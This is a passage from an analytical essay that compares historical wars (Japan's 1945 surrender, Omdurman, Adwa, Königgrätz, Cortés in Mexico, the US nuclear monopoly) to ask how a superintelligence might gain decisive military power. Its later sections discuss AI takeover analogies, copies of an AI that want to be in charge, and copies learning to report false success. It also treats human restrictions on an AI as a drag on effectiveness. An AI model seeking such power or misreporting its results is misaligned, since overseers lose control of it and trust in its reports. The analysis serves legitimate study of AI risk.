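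Frank now believes that the emperor's intervention did more to break the generals' will than either the bombs or the Soviet attack. Kawabe expressed resignation in his diary only when he learned that the emperor had lost confidence in the army. When Anami explained why he finally gave in, he mentioned only the emperor's personal plea. The dispute therefore depends largely on why the emperor changed his mind on the afternoon of 9 August, but nobody recorded his conversation with Kido.

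In *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993), the political scientist Robert Pape argued that governments give in when they can no longer hold their territory, and rarely because an enemy is killing their civilians. On this view, the blockade, the loss of Okinawa in June and the Soviet attack persuaded Japan's leaders that they could not defend the home islands, and the atomic bombs added little. The emperor's reasons on 10 August fit this fairly well, since he complained that the defences near Tokyo were unfinished and that new divisions had no weapons. But those problems also existed in July, so they do not explain the timing. According to Frank, accurate reports of the defeat in Manchuria had not reached Tokyo when the emperor decided, so that defeat does not explain the timing either.

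Fear of revolt may have mattered as much as fear of invasion. The emperor referred to conditions at home in both conferences and in both public statements. Yonai called the bombs and the Soviet attack a godsend because they let the government stop the war without admitting it feared its own people.

### Removing one cause at a time

Historians have tried to settle the question by imagining August 1945 without the bombs, without the Soviet attack, or without both. They usually ask whether Japan would have surrendered before 1 November, the planned date of the landing on Kyushu.

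| What happens | Whose view | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bombs, no Soviet attack | Hasegawa | Japan most likely fights on | Togo's telegram; no change of policy after Hiroshima |
| | Frank | The government surrenders by the end of August or very early September | The bombs make an invasion unnecessary; hunger and fear of revolt |
| | Kido and Sakomizu | The bomb could have ended the war without the Soviets | Their later testimony, though both gave different accounts elsewhere |
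| Soviet attack, no bombs | Hasegawa | Surrender soon after the attack, almost certainly before November | The end of mediation; fear of a Soviet occupation |
| | Barton Bernstein | Surrender before November "far more likely than not" | The impact of Soviet entry on top of blockade and bombing |
| | Asada | Japan might not surrender before November | The generals' will to fight on after the attack |
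| | Frank | Surrender between early September and early October | Hunger and bombed railways; armies overseas obey sooner |
| Neither | US Strategic Bombing Survey, 1946 | Surrender by the end of December, probably before November | Interviews with Japanese officials and a general study of the facts |
| | Frank | Surrender probably between the end of August and the end of October | Bombed railways, famine and fear of revolt |

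The Bombing Survey's prediction was influential for decades, until Bernstein showed in 1995 that the Survey's interviews with officials did not support it. Hasegawa, Asada and Frank all accept his criticism, but Frank reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. On 11 August the American air commanders issued a directive that shifted their main effort from cities to railways. Nearly half of Japan's population lived on the main island from Tokyo westwards. Frank thinks that without trains to bring food, millions would have fled the cities within weeks, and that the emperor would then have stepped in to save the throne. This is plausible but hard to test, because the war ended before the campaign could take effect.

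Frank gives the bomb more credit than Hasegawa does, yet he predicts that the Japanese government would probably have surrendered by the end of October in every case. By his account, the bombs decided when Japan surrendered but probably not whether it would. Even a few weeks' delay would have mattered enormously, because about ten million Japanese were on the edge of starvation when the war ended, people were dying every day in the countries Japan occupied, and a longer war would have put more Japanese civilians in Soviet hands. Frank cites estimates that 300,000 to 500,000 Japanese died in Soviet captivity even with the surrender in August.

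Hasegawa also predicts only that two bombs would not have been enough while Japan waited for an answer from Moscow. He does not know how many would have been enough. The Americans could have used a third bomb after about 19 August and had scheduled production of seven before November.

The effects of the bomb and the Soviet attack are also hard to separate, because the bomb affected at least the timing of the attack. Hasegawa thinks Stalin feared after Hiroshima that Japan would surrender before he could claim the territory the Americans had promised him, and so brought his attack forward by 48 hours. Frank estimates that without the bombs the attack would have come ten days to two weeks later.

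### Surrender terms and recent work

Some historians have argued that the United States needed neither event, because Japan would have surrendered in July if the Allies had promised to keep the emperor. Frank and Hasegawa both reject this. Sato had recommended almost exactly that bargain to Togo in July, and Togo had turned it down. American codebreakers read the exchange, and President Truman's advisers had a summary by 22 July. Hasegawa does think the war might have been shorter and the peace party stronger if the proclamation had included such a promise and Stalin's signature. Frank thinks the promise might just as easily have encouraged the emperor to hold out for more.

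In *Unconditional* (2020), Marc Gallicchio argues that Roosevelt and Truman insisted on unconditional surrender because they wanted a free hand to remove militarism from Japanese society. Three of the four reviewers in *Roundtable XXIII-18* (Stoler, Guthrie-Shimizu and colleagues, 2022) praise the book, but the fourth, Hasegawa, complains that it neglects Japanese and Soviet sources. Another reviewer, Zachary Shore, believes that a clear promise about the emperor could have saved several hundred thousand lives. Gallicchio replies that nobody can test such claims against evidence.

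The evidence from Tokyo has not improved much. In an updated interview published in 2023, Hasegawa says there is no "smoking gun" for either side. The Japanese government burned many of its papers before the occupation began, and the records of the imperial household and Anami's diary were still closed. He still maintains that the circumstantial evidence favours the Soviet attack. His case is good for Togo and the other politicians who had relied on Moscow, but for the emperor, the evidence does not clearly favour either the bomb or the Soviet attack.

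### What it took to drop the bomb

A country with a design for an atomic bomb still needed factories to build one. The Manhattan Project, which built the American bombs, cost about 2 billion dollars and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. About 4 per cent of the money went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, while more than four-fifths went to the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state that made enriched uranium and plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, and Oak Ridge took until July 1945 to produce enough.

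The bombs weighed more than four tonnes each, and the B-29 was the only American bomber that could carry one to Japan from the bases available. Developing and building the B-29s cost about 3 billion dollars, more than the bombs did. The first B-29s to attack Japan flew from China in 1944, using fuel that other aircraft brought over the Himalayas, and achieved little. They became effective after American troops took the Mariana Islands that summer, in fighting that killed more than 5,000 Americans. Both atomic missions took off from Tinian, one of these islands, about 2,400 kilometres from Tokyo. Engineers had built huge airfields there, and ships could supply them because the US Navy controlled the surrounding sea.

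The aircraft that bombed Nagasaki also depended on Okinawa. It had a faulty fuel pump and spent most of an hour over its first target, Kokura, which was hidden by smoke and haze. It then had too little fuel to return to Tinian, so it landed on Okinawa with almost none left. American forces had finished capturing the island less than two months earlier.

The small formations that carried the bombs met no serious resistance over either city. Japan was short of fuel and was saving its aircraft for the expected invasion, so it seldom sent fighters against small groups of high-flying bombers. In 1942 its air force could have made such a mission far more dangerous, if the Americans had had a base within range.

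Japanese leaders' estimates of American production also affected how they judged the threat. Toyoda believed that the Americans could not make enough nuclear material to drop atomic bombs often, and so did Kawabe, who knew something of the physics. They were wrong, because the American plants could by then supply about three bombs a month. Both men cared less about the two cities already destroyed than about how many more the Americans could destroy, which depended on factories they knew almost nothing about.

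The bomb alone was therefore not enough to defeat Japan. If Frank is right, two bombs were enough to make the government surrender within weeks once Japan had lost its fleet, its imports and control of its airspace. Hasegawa thinks that even then the bombs were not enough as long as Tokyo could hope for help from Moscow. Neither view helps much in predicting how a country with a working navy, enough food and a good chance of hitting back would respond to two atomic bombs, because nobody has used them against such a country.

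## When a gap in weapons did decide the outcome

By August 1945 Japan could do almost nothing to stop an American bomber. Some earlier battles were just as one-sided, and the difference in weapons seems to explain nearly everything about them. These battles are the best evidence against the view that victory comes from whole military systems.

### Omdurman

On 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 26,000 under Herbert Kitchener fought roughly 50,000 Mahdist soldiers outside Omdurman, on the Nile. The Mahdist state had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. War History Online's *battle of omdurman* lists 44 Maxim guns, an early machine gun, and 80 artillery pieces on Kitchener's side, with nearly half of the artillery on gunboats. Most Mahdists carried spears, swords or old rifles. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* gives Kitchener's losses as 48 dead and 434 wounded. Winston Churchill, who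 fought there as a young cavalry officer, put the Mahdist dead at 9,700 in *The River War*, his history of the campaign. By these figures, about 200 Mahdists died for each of Kitchener's soldiers killed.

Results within the battle also varied with the weapons used. In the first attack, about 14,000 Mahdists charged across an open plain. The British battalions, armed with magazine rifles, stopped them about 800 yards away. The attackers got within 300 yards of the Sudanese battalions in Kitchener's army, who had older single-shot rifles, though the British were also better marksmen. Later the 21st Lancers, fewer than 400 men, charged with lances and swords into a dry watercourse that hid about 2,700 Mahdists. The Lancers lost 70 men in two minutes, about a seventh of the army's losses that day. The survivors then dismounted and used their carbines to drive off the same Mahdists.

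The Mahdists' mistakes helped Kitchener. Two of their forces, which together outnumbered one of his brigades by seven to one, attacked it one after the other, so its commander had time to turn his battalions round. His men fired so wildly that they had about three rounds each left when a British battalion arrived, and the leading Mahdists were then 100 yards away. Churchill thought the brigade's position would have been almost hopeless if the attacks had come together. He also thought it lucky that the Khalifa, the Mahdist ruler, attacked at dawn rather than during the night before. Kitchener's generals did not want to fight among the houses, so they were anxious to take the city before the Mahdists could get back into it.

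Even so, Churchill wrote that the Khalifa "was conquered on the railway". Kitchener's engineers began a line across the Nubian Desert in 1897, and by July 1898 it ran 385 miles to where the Nile and the Atbara meet. Before they finished it, a box of biscuits from Cairo reached the front in ten stages by train, boat and camel, and on one route the camels lost at least 30 per cent of their loads. Once the line was complete, trains delivered three months' stores in less than a week. An earlier line had carried new gunboats, in pieces, past the Nile's rapids. At Omdurman, gunboat fire saved Kitchener's Camel Corps when the Mahdists were about to cut it off.

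An earlier expedition to Sudan had modern weapons but lacked this supply. In 1883 a British officer, William Hicks, led about 10,000 Egyptian troops with breech-loading rifles, artillery and machine guns away from the Nile into dry country. They were desperate for water when the Mahdists surrounded them and killed nearly all of them. The troops were also badly trained, which weakened them further.

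The railway and the weapons were both decisive at Omdurman, but for different outcomes. Kitchener could hardly have brought so large an army to the city in 1898 without the railway. But the railway does not explain why losses were 200 to one in his favour. Without its machine guns, artillery and modern rifles, the same army might have lost the battle, and would certainly have lost far more men.

### Adwa

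On 1 March 1896 the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II destroyed an Italian army of about 15,000 near Adwa, in northern Ethiopia. Most of his roughly 100,000 soldiers had rifles, many of them modern imports, and Churchill reports that their weapons had come mainly through French channels. About 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side were killed and nearly 4,000 were captured. Estimates of the Ethiopian dead run from just under 4,000 to 7,000, so the two sides' death tolls were roughly equal.

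The contrast with Omdurman suggests that that battle was so one-sided largely because the Mahdists lacked comparable weapons. But the battles also differed in other ways. At Adwa, the Ethiopians outnumbered the Italians by at least five to one, and the Italians blundered. According to *Battle of Adwa (Adowa), 1896* (Jonas, 2008), the Italians planned to occupy strong positions at night and invite an attack, but one brigade went too far and almost marched into the Ethiopian camp. Menelik's troops then beat the scattered Italian forces in three separate fights. The military history site Weapons and Warfare adds that the Ethiopians fought in loose order, which suited the rifles of the period, and took most of their losses when they bunched together for the final rush.

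Menelik also had to get his army to Adwa, a march of almost 600 miles in five months, according to Harvard University's *The Battle of Adwa*. By late February both armies were short of food, and the Ethiopians, who were living off the land, would soon have had to disperse. But the Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, had less than five days' provisions left, and the government in Rome wanted action. Jonas credits Menelik with manoeuvring Baratieri into a position that exposed his supply lines. Baratieri wanted to retreat, but some of his officers talked him out of it.

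### Better rifles in 1866 and 1870, similar tanks in 1940

Wars between European states make it easier to separate the effects of weapons from those of military systems, because the two sides had more in common. In 1866 Prussia fought Austria with the needle gun, a breech-loading rifle that a soldier could fire up to five times a minute and reload lying down. The Austrians had muzzle-loaders, which were slower, and soldiers normally had to stand up to load them.

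The armies met at Königgrätz, in Bohemia, on 3 July, with about 220,000 men on each side. The Austrians had excellent artillery, according to Weapons and Warfare, while museum-digital, an online museum catalogue, describes the Prussian artillery as ineffective. The catalogue credits the victory to the Prussian infantry's training, tactics and rifles, and reports that two Prussian divisions destroyed 38 of the 49 battalions they fought from four Austrian corps. Austrian tactics made the needle gun more effective, because its range was short and the Austrians relied on bayonet charges, which brought them close to it in dense formations. Latta (2023), in *Battle of Königgrätz*, also credits open, flexible tactics as well as the rifle. The Prussians also needed their third army to arrive in time, and their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had used five railways to bring his forces to the frontier.

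Other armies rushed to buy breech-loaders within days of the battle. When Prussia and its German allies fought France in 1870, the French had the better rifle, the Chassepot. Its range was more than twice the needle gun's, according to TheCollector's *The 3 Key Battles That Decided the Franco-Prussian War*. At Gravelotte, on 18 August, the Germans lost about 20,000 men and the French about 12,000, but the French withdrew into the fortress of Metz and the Germans surrounded them there. Another French army surrendered at Sedan two weeks later, along with Emperor Napoleon III.

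The Germans had better artillery in 1870, so this was not simply a victory of organisation over weapons. Prussia had won in 1866 with a better rifle but worse artillery, the reverse of its position in 1870. In both wars it had a general staff that planned campaigns in peacetime. Understanding Society's *The Franco-Prussian War* (2009) emphasises how well the Prussians coordinated their railways in 1870, and according to Weapons and Warfare, the staff's advantage lasted much longer than any technical lead. But these two wars cannot show that the staff was the reason Prussia won, because it also had a good system of conscription and reserves in both.

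In 1940 France had more than 3,000 tanks and Germany attacked with about 2,400. The heaviest French tanks had armour twice as thick as any German tank's. But many French tanks had no radio, and their commanders often had to load and aim the gun as well as direct the crew. Germany put its tanks into ten armoured divisions with their own infantry and artillery, while France spread many of its tanks among infantry units. Germany also had the stronger air force. The tanks were too close in quality to explain why France collapsed in six weeks. The German plan also depended on the Allies sending their best forces to the wrong place.

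### Dupuy's six systems

Trevor Dupuy thought that armies had rarely found the right way to use their weapons. In *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980), which the Dupuy Institute quotes, he named only six tactical systems in which weapons and tactics clearly matched and produced decisive results with few losses:

- Macedonia under Alexander the Great, about 340 BC
- Rome under Scipio and Flaminius, about 200 BC
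- the Mongols under Genghis Khan, about 1200
- England under Edward I, Edward III and Henry V, about 1350
- France under Napoleon, about 1800
- Germany, about 1940

The six cases on Dupuy's list average about one every 400 years. Dupuy argued that absorbing a new weapon into tactics and organisation had mattered more than inventing it, and that a mismatch between the two usually led to bloody and inconclusive battles. He chose the six partly for their success in battle, so the list cannot prove that matching weapons to tactics causes success. Nor did such a match guarantee victory in war, since England eventually lost the Hundred Years War, as Napoleon and Nazi Germany lost theirs.

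### The conquest of Mexico

Writers on AI cite the conquest of Mexico because a few hundred Spaniards appear to have overthrown an empire of several million people. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, according to a 2020 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for the research group AI Impacts. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* lists 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, fell in August 1521.

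The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, while the Aztecs fought with wooden clubs edged with volcanic glass. Horsemen could break up infantry in open country but were much less useful on the causeways and in the streets of an island city. The Spaniards had few guns and little powder, and the guns were slow to fire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall treats the steel sword as the weapon whose value is least in doubt.

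These weapons kept the Spaniards alive in September 1519, when they fought much larger forces from Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. Tlaxcala's leaders then joined the Spaniards. The Aztec emperor let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan, and Cortés took him hostage and tried to rule through him. In the summer of 1520 the city rose against them. By then Cortés had more Spaniards than he had landed with, because he had defeated an expedition sent to arrest him and absorbed its survivors. He still lost hundreds of them in the escape from the city, despite their steel, horses and guns.

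He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous allies. The allies also supplied food and labour. Thousands of porters carried 13 Spanish-built warships in pieces over the mountains from Tlaxcala, and the ships helped to cut off the city's food.

Cortés's Indigenous allies were almost certainly decisive in the fall of Tenochtitlan, since he had already failed to hold the city with far fewer of them. The Spaniards were probably decisive too, because Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without coming close to taking their capital. Ross Hassig explains in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* that the Spaniards acted as shock troops who broke the enemy's formations, and the much larger allied forces exploited the gaps. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) gives more weight to European technology.

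The effect of smallpox is harder to judge. It reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after the Spaniards had fled, and killed the new emperor, Cuitlahuac, along with a large part of the population. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* ranks it equally with Spanish military resources and strategy as a cause of the city's fall. Kokotajlo considers it much less important, because it also struck the Spaniards' allies and because the surviving defenders fought hard through a long siege. If both sides lost the same share of their people, the balance between them might have changed little. But the epidemic also killed rulers and disrupted farming, so it may have weakened the Aztec state more than the death toll suggests. People often cite a population loss of 90 per cent, but that loss took about a century, so it helps explain why Spain could keep Mexico more than why Tenochtitlan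 fell in 1521.

### What writers on AI take from the conquistadors

Kokotajlo draws on two more conquests. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the years up to 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents were not suffering an epidemic, and they had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did.

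Kokotajlo does not think technology alone explains these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He thinks the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practiced in earlier conquests. He concludes that a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes conquer a large part of the world. An AI might do it by advising one group of people against another, without inventing new physical technology. He stresses that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

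Kokotajlo argues that three such conquests by people from the same small region in the same period are unlikely to be luck. But other Spaniards failed with similar weapons. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom only four are known to have survived. Hernando de Soto had served under Pizarro in Peru, so he had the kind of experience Kokotajlo describes. He landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses. His expedition fought its way across the region for four years, lost about half its men, including de Soto, and made no lasting conquests. He found no single empire whose emperor he could capture and whose resentful subjects he could recruit.

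Albuquerque's victories are the best evidence that conquest did not require an epidemic. But he was taking ports, which Portuguese ships could reinforce, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. Ships also supplied Cortés in Mexico. The Spanish crown did not organise his expedition, but men, horses and gunpowder kept arriving from the Caribbean.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if only one country had superintelligence, it "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". The Spaniards overwhelmed Tenochtitlan in 1521 with tens of thousands of allies, but they had barely escaped from the city a year earlier. Kokotajlo's comparison is closer to the history because it gives alliances a central place. It also suggests that divisions among the people under attack can matter as much as the attacker's technology.

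### The American nuclear monopoly

Dupuy considered strategic nuclear weapons a possible exception to his rule that new weapons do not change the balance of power until armies build a tactical system around them. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and, in June 1948, blockaded West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air and did not use the bomb.

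One reason was that the United States had very few bombs. Production slowed after the war, and it had only nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. It kept them unassembled, and a team of specialists needed about two days to prepare each one.

Delivery was also uncertain. In 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry atomic bombs, and they would have had to fly deep into the Soviet Union with poor maps and against working air defences. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The army's ability to advance gave Stalin a partial counter to the bomb even before he had one of his own.

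American leaders were also unwilling to start such a war. President Truman kept the bombs under civilian control, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home. But a few people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though Russell mostly argued for threatening war to make Stalin accept international control of atomic weapons.

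Since the United States never tried to impose its will in this way, the case does not show that the attempt would have failed. Its stockpile was growing quickly by 1949, and a campaign lasting several years could have killed many millions of people. But controlling the Soviet Union would have required occupying troops, who would first have had to deal with the Soviet army. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, although nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

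### The conditions for a lopsided victory

In the cases where weapons come closest to explaining the outcome, the gap was very wide, the losing side had neither the weapon nor a good counter to it, and the winner could supply its forces and exploit their success.

| Case | Gap in weapons | Other side's access or counter | Better-armed side's ability to supply and exploit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
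| Hicks's expedition, 1883 | Wide | Surrounded him in dry country | Poor | Better-armed side destroyed |
| Omdurman, 1898 | Very wide | Little | Good, by rail and river | About 200 Mahdists died for each of Kitchener's men |
| Adwa, 1896 | Small | Had bought rifles | Poor | Italy lost |
| Königgrätz, 1866 | Wide in rifles only | Better artillery, poorly suited tactics | Good | Prussia won |
| Tenochtitlan, 1520 | Very wide | Surrounded the Spaniards in the city | Poor | Spaniards driven out |
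| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | Very wide | Some countermeasures | Good, with allies and ships | City fell |
| Nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Very wide | Large army near Western Europe | Doubtful | No control of the Soviet Union |

The Gulf War fits this pattern too, although Biddle's simulations suggest that Iraq had a counter available and failed to use it.

An army can counter a weapon with obstacles or tactics as well as with another weapon. During the siege of 1521, the Aztecs planted stakes in the lake to trap the Spanish ships and learned to scatter when the cannon fired, but they had no time to learn to make steel or breed horses. The Mahdists had more than a decade to find modern weapons, but their state was isolated. Menelik, in contrast, could buy rifles from competing European governments.

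Rich states usually catch up faster. France had a better rifle than Prussia four years after Königgrätz, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima. Cortés took a little over two years to capture Tenochtitlan, and Kitchener took about two and a half to reach Omdurman and win. Both would probably have faced a much more even fight if their opponents could have copied their weapons in that time.

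## Which obstacles to coordination a superintelligence would escape

Governments have often copied a rival's rifle within a few years. Copying how the best armies fight is much harder, even though published manuals describe it. RAND researchers studying military innovation for the US Army found rigid command, unsuitable doctrine, poor training and weak support so common in the developing world that better hardware alone would not help many states. An AI system might not share these human and organisational failings. If it didn't, the importance of integration in past wars would be a reason to fear a superintelligence more.

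### Why most armies never master the modern system

The modern system relies on sergeants and lieutenants who can choose their own routes under fire. In a professional army, a soldier usually serves for several years before leading a group of ten, and an officer for fifteen or more before commanding a battalion. Leaders also die in war at a higher rate than the people they lead. About 17 per cent of British army officers died in the First World War, compared with about 12 per cent of other ranks. An army that expands in wartime therefore needs more junior leaders while it is losing the ones it has.

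Trained leaders also need permission to act. An officer who has seen a colleague punished for a failed initiative will wait for orders, and a general who thinks his subordinates incompetent will write very detailed ones. Some armies have reduced their need for initiative by scripting the battle. Before Egypt attacked Israel across the Suez Canal in October 1973, its soldiers rehearsed their individual tasks repeatedly, and the crossing went very well. On 14 October Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the part they had rehearsed, and the Israelis knocked out more than 200 of them in a day.

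Some rulers do not want a capable army, because it could overthrow them. Biddle and Zirkle (1996), in *Technology, Civil-Military Relations, and Warfare in the Developing World*, compared Iraq with North Vietnam. They argued that bad relations between rulers and officers kept Iraq from making full use of its sophisticated weapons, while North Vietnam handled its own much better.

*Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011), the dissertation behind *The Dictator's Army* (2015), describes how a ruler's fear affects promotions, training, command and the flow of information in his army. At worst, he promotes officers for loyalty and passes over those who fight well, restricts training, makes decisions himself, divides authority among his commanders and limits what units may tell each other.

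Talmadge doubts that wealth, culture or type of government can explain most differences in performance, because they change too slowly. They cannot explain why China's army fought well against the United States in 1950 and poorly against Vietnam in 1979, or why some Iraqi units in 1991 fought while others surrendered at once. She therefore compared pairs of enemies that were alike in most other ways. North and South Vietnam had similar populations and levels of development, and the South had enormous American aid, but the South generally fought worse. The exception was its 1st Division, which the South's leaders treated much better than the rest of the army, and which fought about as well as North Vietnamese units in the major battles. This is her best evidence, because the division came from the same country as the units that fought badly. However, the government may have trusted the division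 because it was already good, which would weaken the evidence.

Iran and Iraq both followed the harmful practices at the start of their 1980–1988 war. Iran had three times as many people and Iraq had more and better weapons, but neither could turn its advantage into victory. Most of the first six years were a stalemate. Saddam Hussein gave his commanders more freedom after serious defeats in 1986, and in 1988 his army won a series of well-coordinated offensives.

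Information also gets lost on its way up the chain of command. Ryan Grauer argues in *Commanding Military Power* (2016) that an army's fighting power depends on how well its command structure copes with uncertainty, and therefore on whether useful reports reach someone who can act on them. Fear makes the loss of information worse. On the morning of 5 June 1967, while Israeli aircraft were destroying the Egyptian air force on the ground, Egypt's high command told Jordan that it had destroyed 75 per cent of the attackers, and Jordan joined the war within hours.

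Even honest reports lose information and arrive late when they pass through many layers of command. Suppose each leader can manage five subordinates, so that an army of about 78,000 soldiers needs seven layers. If each layer takes ten minutes to pass on a report and keeps 90 per cent of what matters in it, the top commander gets less than half of what mattered in the soldier's report, 70 minutes late.

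### Which of these limits would bind a machine

An AI system that planned better than any human general and could run as many copies of itself as its computers allowed might still be unable to get enough weapons, fuel and sensors.

A superintelligence could easily copy its skills, even though they would be hard to acquire. Giving 10,000 sergeants five years of experience each takes 50,000 years of service, and the army has to start again when they die. Software that has learned to lead a squad can run on 10,000 machines as soon as someone installs it, and the skill is not lost when a machine is destroyed. The AI would still need time to learn about anything new. An enemy's new jammer has to appear in the field before anyone can study it, and a simulator includes only what its designers put in. But what one copy learned could reach the others in minutes, while a useful change can take weeks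 to pass between Ukrainian brigades.

It is harder to judge whether a superintelligence would escape the problem of disloyalty. A dictator fears his generals because they want things he does not want them to have, including his position. Copies of an AI that all want the same result in the world have little reason to overthrow one another. But if each copy wants to be in charge, every new copy is a rival. Copies might also come to want different things as they learned from different experiences, or an enemy might tamper with some of them. The AI would need a way to check what its copies want, and human developers have no reliable method of doing that with today's systems.

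A human government that put such an AI in command of its forces but did not trust it would be in the position of a dictator who distrusts his own army. It would want to limit what the copies could tell each other, keep decisions in human hands and split authority between several systems. These precautions may be wise, but they closely resemble the practices that Talmadge blames for poor performance in battle, and the government could lose much of the coordination it had hoped to gain.

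Limited attention is a simpler obstacle. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, explain that military staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information needed to know what is possible, so each officer holds part of it and passes judgements up. An AI could assign a copy to every unit and read all the reports as they came in. If each leader in the earlier example could manage 50 subordinates, the same army would need only three layers. The top commander would then receive roughly 73 per cent of what the soldier saw, 30 minutes later. Running more copies takes more computing power, but a state can buy that faster than it can train senior officers.

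The value of faster planning depends on how long everything else takes. If an enemy missile launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes, spending 19 of them on planning leaves almost no time to strike, so cutting the planning to one minute makes a large difference. But if a brigade needs eight hours to drive to its new position, the same cut saves less than 4 per cent of the total time.

Copies of one system would also share the same vocabulary and habits, so they would seldom misunderstand each other. They would have no careers to protect and would therefore have less reason to hide bad news. But jamming could still block their radio messages, and a unit that transmits may reveal its position.

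| Obstacle in human armies | Would it bind an AI that can copy itself? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Years of training | Mostly not | Copying spreads a skill at once, but new enemy methods still take time to learn |
| Too few junior leaders | No, given enough computers | Every vehicle or squad can have its own copy |
| Divided loyalty | Uncertain | Copies must want the same result, and go on wanting it |
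| Rulers who fear a coup | Only under human rulers | People who distrust the AI may restrict it as dictators restrict armies |
| Limited attention | Mostly not | More copies can read more reports |
| Slow planning | No | Plans take seconds, although troops and supplies move no faster |
| Distorted reports | Partly | Fewer layers and no careers at stake, but copies might still learn to report false success |
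| Broken communications | Yes | Jamming and damage cut off machines as well as people |

### Why such an actor might gain the most

If integration wins wars, and human limits are the main reason it is rare, then an actor without those limits has the most to gain from integration. A common objection to belief in wonder weapons is that an invention is worth little until an army has learned to use it. This is a good objection when someone has only an invention, but it is much weaker against a system that might train its forces to use the invention as fast as it could build it.

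Biddle's work on how technology and skill interact strengthens the argument. In his simulations of 73 Easting, one uncorrected Iraqi error was enough for a technologically superior attacker to annihilate the defence. An AI that had better weapons and noticed every mistake could do the same to many armies that look strong on paper.

It is less clear how much a superintelligence would gain against a first-rate army. History lets us compare good human armies with bad ones, but not the best human armies with the best possible army. If an army exposes only a twentieth of its troops, weapons that kill every soldier they can see destroy only 5 per cent of it. An AI that halved that exposure would lose 2.5 per cent. That is a small improvement, so a superintelligence might defend a position only slightly better than good human soldiers already do.

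Attacking probably leaves more room for improvement than defending. The British could not keep their tanks and infantry together at Goodwood, and attackers in Ukraine struggle to gather and disperse again before drones find them. Nobody has yet gathered and dispersed thousands of small groups at once in this way, which is largely a problem of timing and communication.

The argument also depends on the assumption that integration wins wars. Rotte and Schmidt found that numerical strength remained crucial to winning battles, so an AI with perfect coordination but very few machines could still lose. Biddle's theory covers only land campaigns.

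### Local knowledge and broken links

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) covers how AI might change the competition between centralised and decentralised command. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND team expects mission command to survive, rather than give way to a single brilliant machine that directs everything or to swarms that make their own decisions. The team thinks so because commanders are short of information more than of thinking power. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and that difference remains even though AI makes both more capable.

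Suppose two copies of the same AI lead forces on opposite banks of a river and lose contact. One finds that the enemy has blown up the only bridge and calls off the attack. Because the copies reason alike, each can work out what the other would do with any given information. But the second copy has not seen the bridge, and even if it considers that the bridge might be gone, it may have no way to find out in time.

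Sending every observation to a central computer would solve this only while the communication links worked, and an enemy would try hard to break them. Ukraine disrupted Russian links in February 2026 by restricting Russia's use of Starlink on drones.

The RAND team makes a good case that even a superintelligence would have to delegate. The AI could still gain significantly, because copies of itself might be ideal subordinates under mission command. An earlier RAND theory of command, explored through six modern battles, described an ideal plan as one so sound and well understood that the commander could leave before the fighting started without affecting the outcome. Human commanders rarely come close to this ideal, because their subordinates misunderstand them or want something else. A copy would start with the same understanding of the plan as its commander.

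AI may help human armies delegate too. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* proposes using AI to filter reports so that a junior leader sees only what matters at that moment. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects the commander's stated intent to become decisive if AI pushes war beyond the speed of human thought. An opponent with good AI tools would therefore have some of the same advantages, which would narrow the superintelligence's lead.

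### AI planners and the people who check them

An AI without robots would have to work through people, so it would still face the obstacles of long training, divided loyalties and limited attention. The US Air Force has been studying a mild version of this problem in two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers watch crews plan air operations, build tools to help them, and then compare how crews perform with and without the tools.

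In the July 2025 trial, crews had to choose the best available weapon for a target they had already identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, with about the same accuracy as humans and 30 times as many options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A commander can't read 300 options, so most are useless without a good way to rank them.

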